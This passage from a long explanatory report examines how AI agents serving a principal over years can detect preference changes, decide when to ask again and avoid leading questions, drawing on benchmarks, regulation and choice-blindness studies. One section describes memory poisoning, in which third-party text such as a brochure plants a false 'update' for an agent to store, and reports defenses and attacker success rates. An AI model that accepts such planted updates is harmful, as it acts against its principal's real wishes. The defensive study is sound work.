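Retrieval lowered accuracy. Many memory systems search the history for passages that resemble the current request, so the researchers replaced the full history with the ten best matches. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%, depending on the search method. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. If Ana says that her brother's wife has been ill, a search for "flights" won't return that message, although the illness may be why she now wants to get there quickly. Asking GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to take notes on the relevant conversations and record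 changed preferences didn't help either, and they scored 21.5% and 42.0% from their notes.

The "correct" answers could be arbitrary, since a restaurant fire, for example, doesn't have to make someone prefer plans to stories. To check this, Li and colleagues showed three people the user's old preference and her side of the conversation about the life event, for 60 questions, and asked which of five preferences she now held. The majority agreed with the program on 86.7% of questions, and all three did on 70%. People can therefore work out most of the answers, though perhaps not one in eight. Ambiguity doesn't explain the models' low scores, because the 25 models averaged only 29.9% even on the 42 questions that all three people got right. But 60 questions are a small sample, and these people read one short conversation rather than six months of them.

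The larger limitation for Ana's case is that language models wrote the users' life histories. Real people can change their preferences for reasons they never mention, or live through a fire and win a prize and still want stories.

### Acting on preferences that change

An agent also has to apply what it knows when it makes a booking. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 56 simulated users who have more than 2,000 preferences between them. For each user, the agent handles a series of tasks in food delivery, local services and travel, with 66 software tools. Between tasks it receives new conversations and records of what the user browsed, ordered and reviewed, many of them irrelevant or misleading. Some preferences appear, disappear or change along the way.

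The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3% of tasks on average over four attempts at each. It succeeded on all four attempts for only 33.7% of tasks. The second figure matters more for delegation, since Ana can't check which of the agent's attempts went well.

These scores come from agents that could read the entire history. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell to 45.4% when it had to maintain its own memory instead, and to 43.0% when it had to search stored records. Most of the other strong models also did worse with a memory, though several weak ones improved. A ten-year history is too long to read before every booking, so Ana's agent would have to rely on memory or search.

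Even when Chen and colleagues supplied the user's true current preferences, the Claude models averaged only 51.2% and the DeepSeek models 52.7%. Agents often chose popular or highly rated options over ones that suited the user. They did worse when the right choice depended on something they first had to find out. The Claude models averaged 27.4% on those tasks, compared with 46.0% on tasks that required only knowledge of the user.

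The main scores do not separate tasks that follow a preference change from the rest, so they can't show how much of the failure is due to outdated beliefs. The benchmark does show that an override can also mean the agent ignored a correct entry. If Ana rejects a flight for that reason, changing the entry makes the agent's record worse.

### Learning from corrections

An agent can learn about Ana's preferences by asking her before it acts or from her corrections afterwards. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, using simulated household robots with 40 users and shopping agents with 20. Each experiment had four phases. The agent learned a user's preferences, took a test without feedback, served the same user after the preferences had changed, and took a second test. Nobody told the agent about the change.

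| Agent | Household: before the change | Household: after | Shopping: before the change | Shopping: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household test, the agent that only asked beforehand ended up doing worse than an agent with no memory. It asked when it was unsure, but once it had recorded an answer it was no longer unsure, so it stopped asking and kept serving the old preference. Ana's agent would do the same if it asked "Connecting or direct?" in the first month, recorded "connecting", and did not ask again in year five because it already had an answer. An agent's confidence is therefore a poor guide to when it should ask again.

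Liang and colleagues also prove a general version of this result. If preferences change and the agent never learns from corrections, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If it updates its record after the first mistake following each change, it makes about one mistake per change, however long the arrangement lasts.

Their proof requires the user to notice each mistake and reveal the right choice, as the simulated users did during the learning phases. Ana reads few confirmations by year four, and her agent could make the same mistake 20 times before she mentions it. Some mistakes, such as moving her father against her wishes, are also too harmful for the agent to learn by making them.

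Updating after a single correction also makes an agent easy to mislead. In one of the paper's examples, a user named Kate likes Coke, and the agent brings her one when she is sleepy, but she says she prefers tea when she's sleepy. Her taste in drinks hasn't changed, so the agent should add an exception. The next day the agent brings tea, and she now wants coffee, which is a change in her preference. An agent that reads every correction as a change of mind would soon lose track of what Kate likes, and would rewrite Ana's travel entry after one night in an airport.

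### Real changes and planted memories

The contradiction may come from someone other than the principal. A personal agent reads mail, web pages and shared documents, any of which can contain a sentence that looks like an update. For example, a nursing home might put "The family now prefers residential care" in its brochure, hoping that an agent will store it. Hossain and colleagues study how an agent can follow real changes of mind without accepting planted updates.

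Two obvious clues to whether a preference has really changed are how long ago the old entry was last confirmed and which channel the new claim arrived through. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only these two. If an attacker can make planted claims look exactly like real changes on both clues, the share of planted claims the rule accepts plus the share of real changes it rejects is at least 100%. A rule that accepts only 10% of planted claims must therefore reject at least 90% of real changes. To do better, the agent has to consider the whole history of what the user has said and done, or ask her, because her answer is new information.

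Their system, CAPTURE, uses both. When a claim contradicts the record, it chooses one of six responses: keep the old entry, add a new one, narrow the old one to certain situations, revise it, hold the claim until more evidence arrives, or ask the user if it is too uncertain to choose among the other five.

Hossain and colleagues compared it with simpler methods in 480 simulated histories:

| Method | Followed real changes | Planted claims that affected its responses |
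|---|---|---|
| Favors the most recent statement | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Accepts changes only through the user's own channel | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% |

CAPTURE scored about two points lower on real changes than the agent that favored recent statements, but was misled much less often. The advantage depended on the attacker. When attackers tailored their claims to the system, they succeeded 24.7% of the time against CAPTURE and 22.1% against the rule about channels, a difference that could be due to chance. An ordinary model trained on the same examples also achieved most of the improvement, so the training data probably mattered more than CAPTURE's design.

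The researchers had created the synthetic histories themselves, so they also collected conversations from 40 people who used an assistant for two to three weeks. They planted claims in these conversations afterwards, then replayed the conversations to each system. CAPTURE's lead over the best simple method in response quality was 4.5 points, compared with 5.4 in the simulations. But whenever CAPTURE asked a question during the replay, it received the correct answer from the participant's notes, whereas Ana might answer in a hurry or not at all.

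### What a detected shift justifies

Detecting a shift gives the agent a reason to doubt an entry, and the strength of that reason limits what the agent may do. Suppose Ana's travel preferences shift once every three years and she reviews ten bookings a month. About four in five alarms from the cumulative sum test would follow a real shift in her override rate if the alarm level were 4, but only about three in ten if it were 2. Even when the rate has shifted, the agent can't tell from the shift what she now wants.

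The agent needs the least evidence to ask Ana a *question*, since a wrong guess takes only a moment of her attention. A weak alarm, or a remark that suggests a change, can be enough.

A *temporary adjustment* needs more evidence and must stay within the authority Ana has already given. For her next three trips, the agent could show her a direct flight beside the cheapest one and let her choose. The travel entry still reads "cheapest fare", and the adjustment ends after the third trip unless she confirms it. Her choices also help explain the overrides, because she is comparing real options. The agent may not start buying direct flights on its own, since an alarm gives it no new permission to spend her money.

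An *update* changes what the agent does by default from then on, so it normally needs a clear statement from Ana through a channel that only she uses. For a small, reversible preference, such as which hotel to book, a consistent run of her own choices may be enough. The update should cover only the cases the evidence covers. If she picks direct flights only for weekend trips, the agent should add an exception for weekends and leave the rest of the entry unchanged.

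If the agent detects by itself a shift in what Ana wants for her father's care, it should not act on it beyond asking her. A model that has read months of her conversations with her brother might infer that she no longer believes children owe their parents care at home. HorizonBench suggests that such inferences are often wrong, and the agent can hardly make a temporary adjustment when the decision is whether to move her father out of his house. It can record the remarks with their dates and mark them as unconfirmed, much as CAPTURE stores a doubtful claim without using it in any response. CAPTURE drops such a claim after about two weeks if nothing supports it. Ana's view of her duty to her father may take months to change, so the agent should keep the remarks at least until it next discusses his care with her.

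## When to ask the principal again

The agent cannot wait for Ana to bring up her father's care again. *Re-elicitation*, or asking the principal again about a preference already on record, takes her time and patience, and she will answer carelessly or not at all if the agent does it too often. But if it asks too rarely, it may act for years on wishes she no longer has. The agent needs a schedule because its own confidence is a poor guide to when to ask.

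### A review interval from three numbers

Three estimates are enough for a rough interval:

- *r*: how many times a year the preference changes
- *L*: what a year of acting on a stale preference costs Ana
- *c*: what it costs her to be asked once

If the agent asks every *T* years, the questions cost *c*/*T* a year. The chance that Ana's preference has changed since her last answer is about *rt* after *t* years. It climbs from 0 to *rT* between one question and the next, so on average it is *rT*/2. The total is therefore

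yearly cost = *c*/*T* + *LrT*/2

A longer interval saves on questions but leaves stale entries in use for longer. The total is lowest at

*T* = √(2*c* / (*rL*))

Suppose a question takes half an hour of Ana's time, worth $20 at $40 an hour, and the preference changes once every five years on average, so *r* is 0.2. If a stale entry costs her $1,000 a year, as the wrong schedule of carers might, the agent should ask again roughly every 5.4 months. If it costs her $50 a year, as the wrong hotel might, the agent should ask every two years.

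These figures are only illustrative, because *r* is a guess for any single entry and *L* is hard to estimate before anything has gone wrong. But rough estimates are good enough, because asking twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the yearly cost by only 25%. Misestimating either *r* or *L* by a factor of four has the same effect.

The formula also assumes that changes occur at random and persist, that Ana never reveals one unless asked, and that her answers are correct. For long intervals, *rt* overstates the chance of a change. Using the exact probability, 1 − *e*^(−*rt*), lengthens the two-year interval to 2.3 years and the 5.4-month interval to 5.5 months. It also shows that a $20 question never pays for itself if a stale entry costs Ana $4 a year or less.

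A stable preference may still need frequent review if the stakes are high. Ana's belief about home care might change only once in 20 years, and a proper conversation about it might take two hours, or $80 of her time. If acting on an outdated belief costs her $5,000 a year, the formula still gives an interval of about ten months between conversations.

Economists including Ricardo Reis (2006) and, later, Andrew Abel, Janice Eberly and Stavros Panageas have used the same trade-off to explain why people check their finances only now and then. If checking takes effort or money, even a perfect planner will do it only at intervals.

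Grouping questions helps because much of the cost of asking one is the interruption. For example, Ana might have ten entries that each change once in five years and each cost her $100 a year while out of date. If each interruption costs her $15 and each question another $1, an agent that asks about the entries separately should ask about each one every 15 months, and questions and mistakes will cost her about $253 a year in total. If the agent instead reviews all ten at once, each review costs $25, and it should hold one every six months, which lowers the total to $100 a year.

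### Before an act that cannot be undone

The interval formula suits losses that build up gradually. Selling a house on a stale preference does all its damage at once, so the agent should consider the chance that the entry is stale on the day of the sale. If *r* is 0.2 per year, an entry Ana last confirmed three years ago is stale with probability 1 − *e*^(−0.6), or 45%. The agent should multiply this chance by the loss. If the result is greater than the burden of asking Ana, it should ask her.

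| Act | Loss if Ana no longer wants it | Expected loss, entry confirmed a month ago | Expected loss, entry confirmed three years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a non-refundable hotel room | $100 | $2 | $45 |
| Dismiss the carers and pay a nursing home | $20,000 | $331 | $9,024 |

If a question costs $20, the agent should ask in every case except the hotel room with a recent entry. The agent should measure an entry's age from the last time Ana confirmed it, in words or by making the choice herself. Her silence and the agent's own bookings should not reset that age.

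A stale entry doesn't always lead to the wrong act. Ana may have changed her reasons for wanting her father at home and still want him there. A current entry can also lead to the wrong act if her circumstances have changed. The calculation also requires a dollar figure for the loss, and nobody can put a sensible one on moving her father against her wishes. For acts like that, it is simpler to require the agent to ask every time, as Ana's entry about his care already does.

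### Why asking more often can make the record worse

The interval formula treats every answer as correct. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) studies what happens when recent events distort the answers. It models a robo-adviser, a program that invests a client's money and asks her at regular intervals how averse she is to risk. Her true risk aversion depends on her age, the state of the economy and her personal circumstances. The program can observe her age and the economy, so it asks only to learn about her circumstances.

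The client's answer also depends on how the stock market has done since the last question:

reported risk aversion = true risk aversion × *e*^(−*β* × *s*)

Here *s* is the average amount by which monthly returns exceeded expectations since the last question, and *β* is how strongly the client reacts. Suppose *β* is 4 and the market returned 5 percentage points less than expected last month. If the program asks every month, the client overstates her risk aversion by 22%. If it asks every three months and returns in the other two months matched expectations, the average shortfall is 1.7 points, and she overstates it by 7%. Good and bad months tend to cancel out over longer intervals.

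To measure how well the program fits the client, Capponi and colleagues use risk tolerance, which is 1 divided by risk aversion. The share of her money that belongs in stocks is roughly proportional to it. Their personalization measure is the expected value, averaged over the whole investment period, of

|estimated risk tolerance − true risk tolerance| / true risk tolerance

A lower figure means a better fit. If Ana's true tolerance calls for 60% in stocks and the program holds 45%, the error is 25%.

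The paper gives an approximate formula for this measure. These are its results with a *β* of 4, a market volatility of 20% a year and a 5% chance each month of a large change in the client's circumstances, all values that the paper uses in its own examples:

| Time between questions | Average error |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% |
| 2 months | 14% |
| 4 months | 12% |
| 6 months | 13% |
| 12 months | 18% |

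Asking every month is about as bad as asking once a year, because monthly answers are too distorted and yearly answers are too old.

Capponi and colleagues prove that their approximation always has a single best interval. The interval is longer for clients who react more strongly to the market, since each answer is less reliable. It is shorter for clients whose circumstances change more often or by more, since old answers go out of date sooner. In the example, the best interval is four months. It falls to three if *β* is 2 instead of 4, and rises to about 11 if the monthly chance of a personal change is 1% instead of 5%. The program should ask every month if the client has no bias, and only once if her circumstances never change.

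Some firms already discourage clients from changing their preferences often. The robo-adviser Wealthfront, quoted by Capponi and colleagues, let clients change their risk score only once a month and encouraged anyone who attempted more than three changes in a year to find another investment manager.

The model assumes the bias, and no real clients took part. Its conclusion also depends on the program replacing each answer with the next one, even though the program has market data and could correct for recent performance. Capponi and colleagues even describe how to estimate *β* from the past trades of similar investors. The program could also ask every month and average the last four answers, which would reduce the effect of one bad month about as much as asking every four months does. The main drawback of frequent questions would then be that they annoy the client.

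A bad phone call about her father could sway Ana's answers about his care, much as a market crash could sway an investor's answers about risk. If the agent asked her every week and acted on each answer, it would eventually act on one she gave the morning after such a call. It should record each answer with its date and wait for several that agree before it changes anything important.

### Fixed dates and triggers

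An agent can ask on fixed dates or when something happens. Both have gaps, and a long delegation needs both.

| When the agent asks | What it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Gradual changes that no event announces | A change soon after one review can stay hidden until the next |
| After a life event, such as a fall or a pay cut | New circumstances and the changes of mind they cause | The answer may reflect shock, and the agent has to know about the event |
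| After a run of overrides | Changes in choices that Ana makes often | It fails if she has stopped reading confirmations |
| Before a costly or permanent act | Stale entries that are about to do serious harm | The question may come when there is little time to think |
| When an entry reaches a certain age | Entries that nobody has looked at | Age alone does not show that anything has changed |

Triggers let the agent hold fewer regular reviews. If triggers promptly catch three quarters of the changes in Ana's preferences, only a quarter remain for the reviews to catch, and the best interval between reviews doubles. An entry that needed a review every two years would need one every four.

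The agent can also use an entry's age to decide how seriously to take an alarm. A year after Ana last confirmed her choice of hotel, the chance that the entry is stale is 18%. An alarm that is three times as likely for a stale entry as for a current one raises that chance to 40%. If a stale entry costs her $50 a year and the next review is a year away, the expected cost of waiting is about $9 without the alarm and $20 with it. If asking her costs $20, the question roughly breaks even after an alarm but isn't worth asking otherwise.

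Choosing when to ask is harder after a life event, because an event that makes a change in preferences more likely can also distort the principal's answer. Capponi and colleagues expect a robo-adviser to get more biased answers if it asks after extreme market movements than if it asks on fixed dates, although they did not model this. Similarly, the day after Ana's father falls is a poor time to ask whether she still wants him at home.

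On the day of the fall, the agent could ask only what can't wait, such as whether to book a night carer for the week. It could ask about the standing instruction some weeks later, when the immediate trouble is over, and make no permanent arrangements in between. How many weeks to wait is a guess, and Ana may prefer to set the number herself on a calm day.

### What financial and medical practice requires

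Brokers and investment managers also serve the same clients for years, and their regulators have written rules on when to check a client's details. The US rule appears in *SEA Rule 17a-3 and Related Interpretations* (2026), from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. A broker must send each customer a copy of her account record within 30 days of opening the account, and again at least every 36 months. The record includes her income, net worth and investment objectives. The copy must prominently ask her to mark any corrections, send it back and report future changes.

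The broker must also send the customer an updated record when her investment objectives change, normally within 30 days. If her address changes, the broker must send the notice to her old address, so that a thief who has redirected her mail can't stop her from finding out. Ana's agent could likewise confirm any important change through a channel she was using before the change, so that someone who had taken over her new email account could not approve it.

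The 36 months are not an estimate of how quickly investors change their minds. FINRA's *Notice to Members 01-80* explains that the main purpose of the record is to let regulators check whether brokers' recommendations suited their customers. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, brokers opposed having to update the record periodically. If asking Ana costs $20 and her objective changes once every five years, the interval formula gives 36 months only if a stale objective costs her about $22 a year. For an investment account, the true cost is probably much higher.

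European rules require more frequent reviews. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), which the UK kept in amended form after leaving the EU, a firm that offers periodic suitability assessments must review its recommendations at least once a year, and more often for riskier clients and products. By the same formula, a yearly review is best if a stale objective costs about $200 a year.

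The regulation also lets a firm rely on what a client has told it, unless the firm knows, or ought to know, that the information is "manifestly out of date". This is stricter than the standard for attorneys in the American model law, which concerns only what an attorney actually knows. An agent that had read months of Ana's messages about nursing homes could hardly claim it had no reason to doubt the instruction she gave on the first day.

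*Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, explains how firms should apply the suitability rules in MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. The guidelines came into force in October 2023 (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, 2023). Under them, firms should decide in advance which client details to update, how often, and what to do if the client doesn't reply. A client's retirement, for example, could prompt an update.

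ESMA also warns that a firm might induce a client to update her profile so that an unsuitable product appears suitable. It suggests checking for profiles that change too often or in the days before a recommended investment. The same check would work on Ana's record. If her spending limit goes up the day before the agent makes a purchase that needed the higher limit, someone other than the agent should review how the agent asked her about the limit.

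The two systems also treat a missing answer differently. In the US, a broker is excused from obtaining the details for the account record if the customer fails to supply or update them. Under the European regulation, a firm that lacks the information it needs may not make a recommendation. Ana's agent could follow the American approach for hotels and keep using the old entry if she doesn't reply. For a new commitment about her father, the European approach is safer.

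In medicine, reviews depend more on events. A common American rule of thumb is to review an advance directive at each of five "Ds": a new decade of life, the death of someone close, a divorce, a serious diagnosis, and a decline in health. Only the new decade comes on a fixed schedule, so a person could go ten years without a review. Even if a person's wishes changed just once in 20 years on average, 39% of directives would be out of date by then.

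### Which questions are worth asking

Ana's patience limits how many questions the agent can ask as well as when, so the agent must also choose which ones to ask. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2026) studies this choice for preferences that are missing from the record. It argues that an agent should value an answer by all the later tasks it will improve. In its example, asking about a seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15, and the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking will never ask, because the penalty is always larger than the gain. Over four flights, though, the answer adds 0.20, which is more than the penalty.

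In general, if an answer improves every relevant task by the same amount, it is worth asking for when

expected number of relevant tasks > cost of asking / gain per task

For the seat preference, that means more than three flights. When tasks differ, the agent estimates the value of an answer by adding up, over all types of task,

expected number of tasks × share in which the preference matters × average gain when it does

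If Ana will probably book six flights, and knowing her seat preference would improve two thirds of them by 0.05 each, the answer is worth 0.20. The agent subtracts the burden of asking, plus a penalty if the answer is sensitive. It asks the question with the highest return relative to its burden, recalculates after each answer, and stops when no remaining question is worth asking or it reaches its limit for that session.

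Wang and colleagues tested this on 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes and a series of tasks such as booking flights, choosing restaurants and arranging meetings. Each task earned up to one point, depending on how well the agent's choice suited the user. These are the average scores over ten tasks, after subtracting the cost of the questions:

| Method | Questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|
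| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.289 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 4.918 |
| Ask what a language model considers most important | 11.3 | 5.631 |
| Ask if the answer helps the current task enough | 2.0 | 6.664 |
| Ask if the answer helps later tasks enough | 3.7 | 6.755 |
| Perfect knowledge of the answers and future tasks | 2.1 | 7.058 |

Asking everything led to the best choices of any method without perfect knowledge, but it did worse overall than asking nothing because the researchers applied a penalty for questions and disclosure. If the penalty had been 40% as large, asking everything would have done better than asking nothing. An agent would have to learn from Ana how much she minds being asked.

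Over ten tasks, looking ahead to later tasks added only 0.091 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.06). The benefit was larger over 20 tasks, when about a third of the valuable missing preferences (198 of 576) were worth asking about only because they would be used repeatedly. The rule that considered one task at a time asked about 10 of these 198, and the method that looked ahead asked about 159. Among the 120 users who had such preferences, looking ahead raised the score by 0.263 points, a statistically significant gain.

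The agent still asked too much. With perfect knowledge, the best plan covered only 89 of the 198. The agent did not need a detailed forecast of each user's future. When Wang and colleagues replaced its predictions with the assumption that every type of task was equally likely, the average score hardly changed. That may be because the simulated tasks were so regular, or because the small language model, Qwen3-8B, made poor predictions.

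The simulated users also gave exact answers and never changed their minds. Wang and colleagues note that the answers an agent collects may go stale, but they do not solve the problem. Their rule extends fairly easily to existing entries, because a new answer helps only if the old one is out of date. For a three-year-old entry with a 45% chance of being stale, the gain per task falls from 0.05 to about 0.023, so Ana would need at least seven more flights to justify asking again, compared with four if the agent had never asked. This calculation assumes that a stale entry is no worse than a blank one, but agents with stale entries sometimes do worse than agents with no memory at all, so it may be better to ask sooner.

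A budget for each session can also exclude the most important questions. Asking about any of six of the 27 attributes would have exceeded the agent's budget for one session, so it never asked about them, however often the answers would have been useful. Wang and colleagues suggest letting unused budget accumulate across sessions. A conversation about what Ana owes her father would never fit into the few seconds she gives the agent while it books a flight. The agent should save it for a longer review, perhaps once a year, and tell her beforehand so she can choose the day.

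## How to ask without setting the answer

Suppose Ana told the agent to keep her father in his own home, and the agent carelessly recorded this as "Ana is against nursing homes". At a yearly review it asks her, "You're against nursing homes. Is that still right?" She may say yes and even explain why, although she never held that view. In experiments, people often accept a false account of their own choices, and their later choices can move toward it.

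### False accounts of one's own choices

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but on some trials used a card trick to give them the rejected one instead. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that people noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

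*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the swaps affected later choices. In the experiment, 40 people chose twice from the same pairs of faces, with swaps only in the first round. They chose the same face again 93.3% of the time for pairs without a swap, but only 56.6% of the time for swapped pairs. The experimenters had assigned the swaps at random, so the gap is good evidence that the swaps changed people's choices. When people had missed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so they chose the face they had first rejected more than half the time. This last figure probably exaggerates the effect, because people may be more likely to miss a swap when they hardly cared which face they got.

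Few people have a settled view about a stranger's face. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on political opinions instead, with 140 and 232 people in Sweden. Participants marked on a 100-point scale how far they agreed with 12 statements. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read these answers aloud and confirmed them, and the other half also explained them.

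Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same statements again a few minutes later, their ratings had moved toward the altered answers they had accepted, by about 20 points if they had only confirmed those answers and by about 30 if they had also given reasons for them. A week later, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points.

Those figures leave out the answers people corrected, which tended to be the ones they were surest of. When all altered answers are counted, they shifted 12 to 13 points more than unaltered ones after a few minutes and 5 to 7 points more after a week. Giving reasons added only about 3 points to this difference, which could be due to chance. People who had to give reasons also corrected more of the false answers (53% against 44% in the first experiment), though that could be chance too. Explaining a false answer may therefore help some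 people notice it and make others believe it more firmly.

The effect also varies between countries. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a survey before the 2010 Swedish election. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and their voting intentions moved 16 points toward the false profile on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a group that discussed its true answers. But in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident in altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

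### What happens when the agent reads the record back

A "yes" from Ana is weak evidence that an entry is accurate if she would also have said yes to a false one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an entry misstates her view, and that she confirms accurate entries 95% of the time. If she would accept half of the false ones, as the Swedish participants did, her "yes" lowers the chance of an error only from 20% to 12%. Wu found that 50 people who compared pairs of AI-written answers missed even more, 91% of 200 swaps. At that rate, her "yes" would lower the chance only to 19%.

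The agent could instead ask, "What do you want for your father over the next year?" If her answer matched a false entry only 10% of the time, a match would lower the chance of an error to about 3%. The 10% is a guess, but she can't simply agree with an entry she hasn't seen.

If Ana carelessly confirmed the agent's mistake, the agent would store it as something she had said, with a new date and perhaps a reason. She might not be able to correct it from memory later. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people had to recall their earlier answers to a set of statements. Where they had accepted a false answer, 68% of the answers they recalled had moved toward it.

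A stale preference is a different problem, because Ana did say it. If the agent quotes what she said five years ago and gives the date, it tells her nothing false. The choice blindness experiments apply mainly to entries that the agent inferred, paraphrased badly or took from someone else.

Ana can also be wrong when she rejects an entry. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people rejected an outcome they wanted with great confidence when they had reached it through a mistaken action, and that this changed their later preferences. If Ana says she never gave an instruction, the agent should stop relying on it but keep the original message for her to look at.

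The agent itself may accept a false account of the past. Wu had 15 language models choose between two answers, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. When the conversation included the model's choice but not its reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still almost always noticed. If Ana, or someone using her account, says "You told me last year that the stairlift was a bad idea", the agent should check its records before agreeing.

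### Questions, wording and ready-made answers

A question can change what people do even if it contains no false statement. *Does measuring intent change behavior* (Morwitz et al., 1993) found that people who were asked once whether they intended to buy a product were more likely to buy it afterwards. Asking repeatedly made people with little intention to buy even less likely to buy it. Both effects were smaller among people who had used the product before. *The effect of measuring intent on brand-level purchase behavior* (Fitzsimons and Morwitz, 1996) found that asking car owners about their intent made them more likely to buy their current brand again. By analogy, asking Ana about changing her father's care agency might make her more likely to keep it.

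An average can understate this effect because the same question can push people in opposite directions. Researchers writing for MarketingProfs report that questions about intentions raised purchases among consumers who were inclined to buy and lowered them among those who weren't. If 60% of people became 3 points more likely to buy and 40% became 3 points less likely, the average would rise by only 0.6 points, even though everyone was affected. The researchers attribute this to people recalling intentions they already had and acting on them. The effect would be fairly harmless in a yearly review, but weekly questions about nursing homes might turn a passing thought into a decision.

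The wording of a question can also change the answer. As Kanwal and Tran (2026) note in *Constructive Alignment*, people judge a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are identical. Their answers also depend on the order of the questions and on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. An agent could introduce the same nursing home by asking "Would you like Dad to be safe at night?" or "Would you like Dad to leave his home?", and the principal might answer differently.

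Ticking an answer in advance also pushes Ana towards it. She might take a ticked "keep things as they are" as the agent's recommendation, much as the employees Madrian and Shea studied seem to have taken their employer's default as advice. The comparison isn't exact, because the employees' default took effect if they did nothing, while Ana would still have to press "confirm". But the agent gains little by ticking a box for her, and if she confirms a page of ticked boxes, it can't tell whether she read them.

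Language models that conduct surveys show some of these problems. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reviews three studies of AI voice interviewers, and none reported that an interviewer invented questions or asked them out of order. But changes to the developer's standing instructions can greatly alter how these systems behave and what they ask. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reports that respondents skip fewer questions with an AI phone interviewer than on a web form, but that leading questions are a greater risk.

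Respondents may not notice a leading question. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) describes a small study in which students rated interviews by a chatbot and by a human as similar in quality. People rarely notice when their answers have been swapped, so such ratings are weak evidence of whether the interviewer influenced what they said. These studies also involve surveys by a stranger, whereas Ana's agent would be asking about arrangements it had made itself.

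### When the principal doesn't know enough to answer

If an agent tries to avoid influencing Ana at all by asking only one open question, she may not be able to answer it. If she has never seen a nursing home or heard of respite care (a short stay that gives the family a break), she can't say whether she wants either.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, distinguish three kinds of product features by what a person needs before she can state a preference. Applied to nursing homes, they might look like this:

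| Kind of feature | Example | What Ana needs from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Monthly price | A question |
| Experience | How lively the place feels | Examples to react to, such as visits or photographs |
| Credence | Whether the staff have dementia training | An explanation of why it matters |

In a test of this, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, they could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation. The test counted any preference they wrote down, so it doesn't show whether they would have held it a week later.

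The same paper introduces CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated shoppers looking for clothes, films or books. Each shopper has a target item, taken from a real person's history, but at first knows only some of her own preferences. The agent talks with her for up to five turns, searches the catalog and recommends five items. It succeeds if she picks the target from those five.

GPT-5.2 had the best score on clothes, at 56%, and GPT-4.1 mini had the best scores on films and books, at 46% and 20%. The stronger models usually had little trouble finding the items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to help the shopper discover them. Saracay and colleagues found that none of the five models volunteered explanations of technical features. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said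 clearly.

Access to the shopper's past ratings did not improve the accuracy of the two models that received them, so Ana's agent might still need to explain things even with ten years of records. But replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of example items with complete ones raised its average accuracy from 36% to 46%. Newer models may explain more without such help.

CoShop can't show whether an agent has pushed someone toward a particular answer, because its shoppers have a correct item from the start and an explanation can only reveal what they already wanted. But Ana may have no settled view about night staffing until the agent raises it. If the agent describes falls at home and leaves out falls in nursing homes, it will largely decide the preference it helps her form.

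### A procedure for Ana's yearly review

The procedure below is for costly or lasting matters, such as the care of Ana's father. For hotels, a short list that Ana can edit is enough. Some evidence supports each step, but no known study has tested all five together, with an AI agent or over several years.

1. Ask an open question before showing the record. The agent asks, "How would you like your father to be looked after over the next year?" and saves her answer word for word. If she can't answer, it explains the options first (step 4) and notes that it did so. The choice blindness experiments support this order, since she can't adopt a false entry she hasn't seen. None of them compared it with showing the record first.

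2. Show the record, with its source and date. The agent writes, "On the first day you said, 'Keep Dad in his own home.'" It labels anything it inferred as a guess. Ana can choose "still right", "I've changed my mind" or "I never wanted this", with nothing ticked in advance, and say how sure she is. The Argentine results suggest that low confidence can be a sign of a false entry. Whether labels and dates help people catch mistakes is untested.

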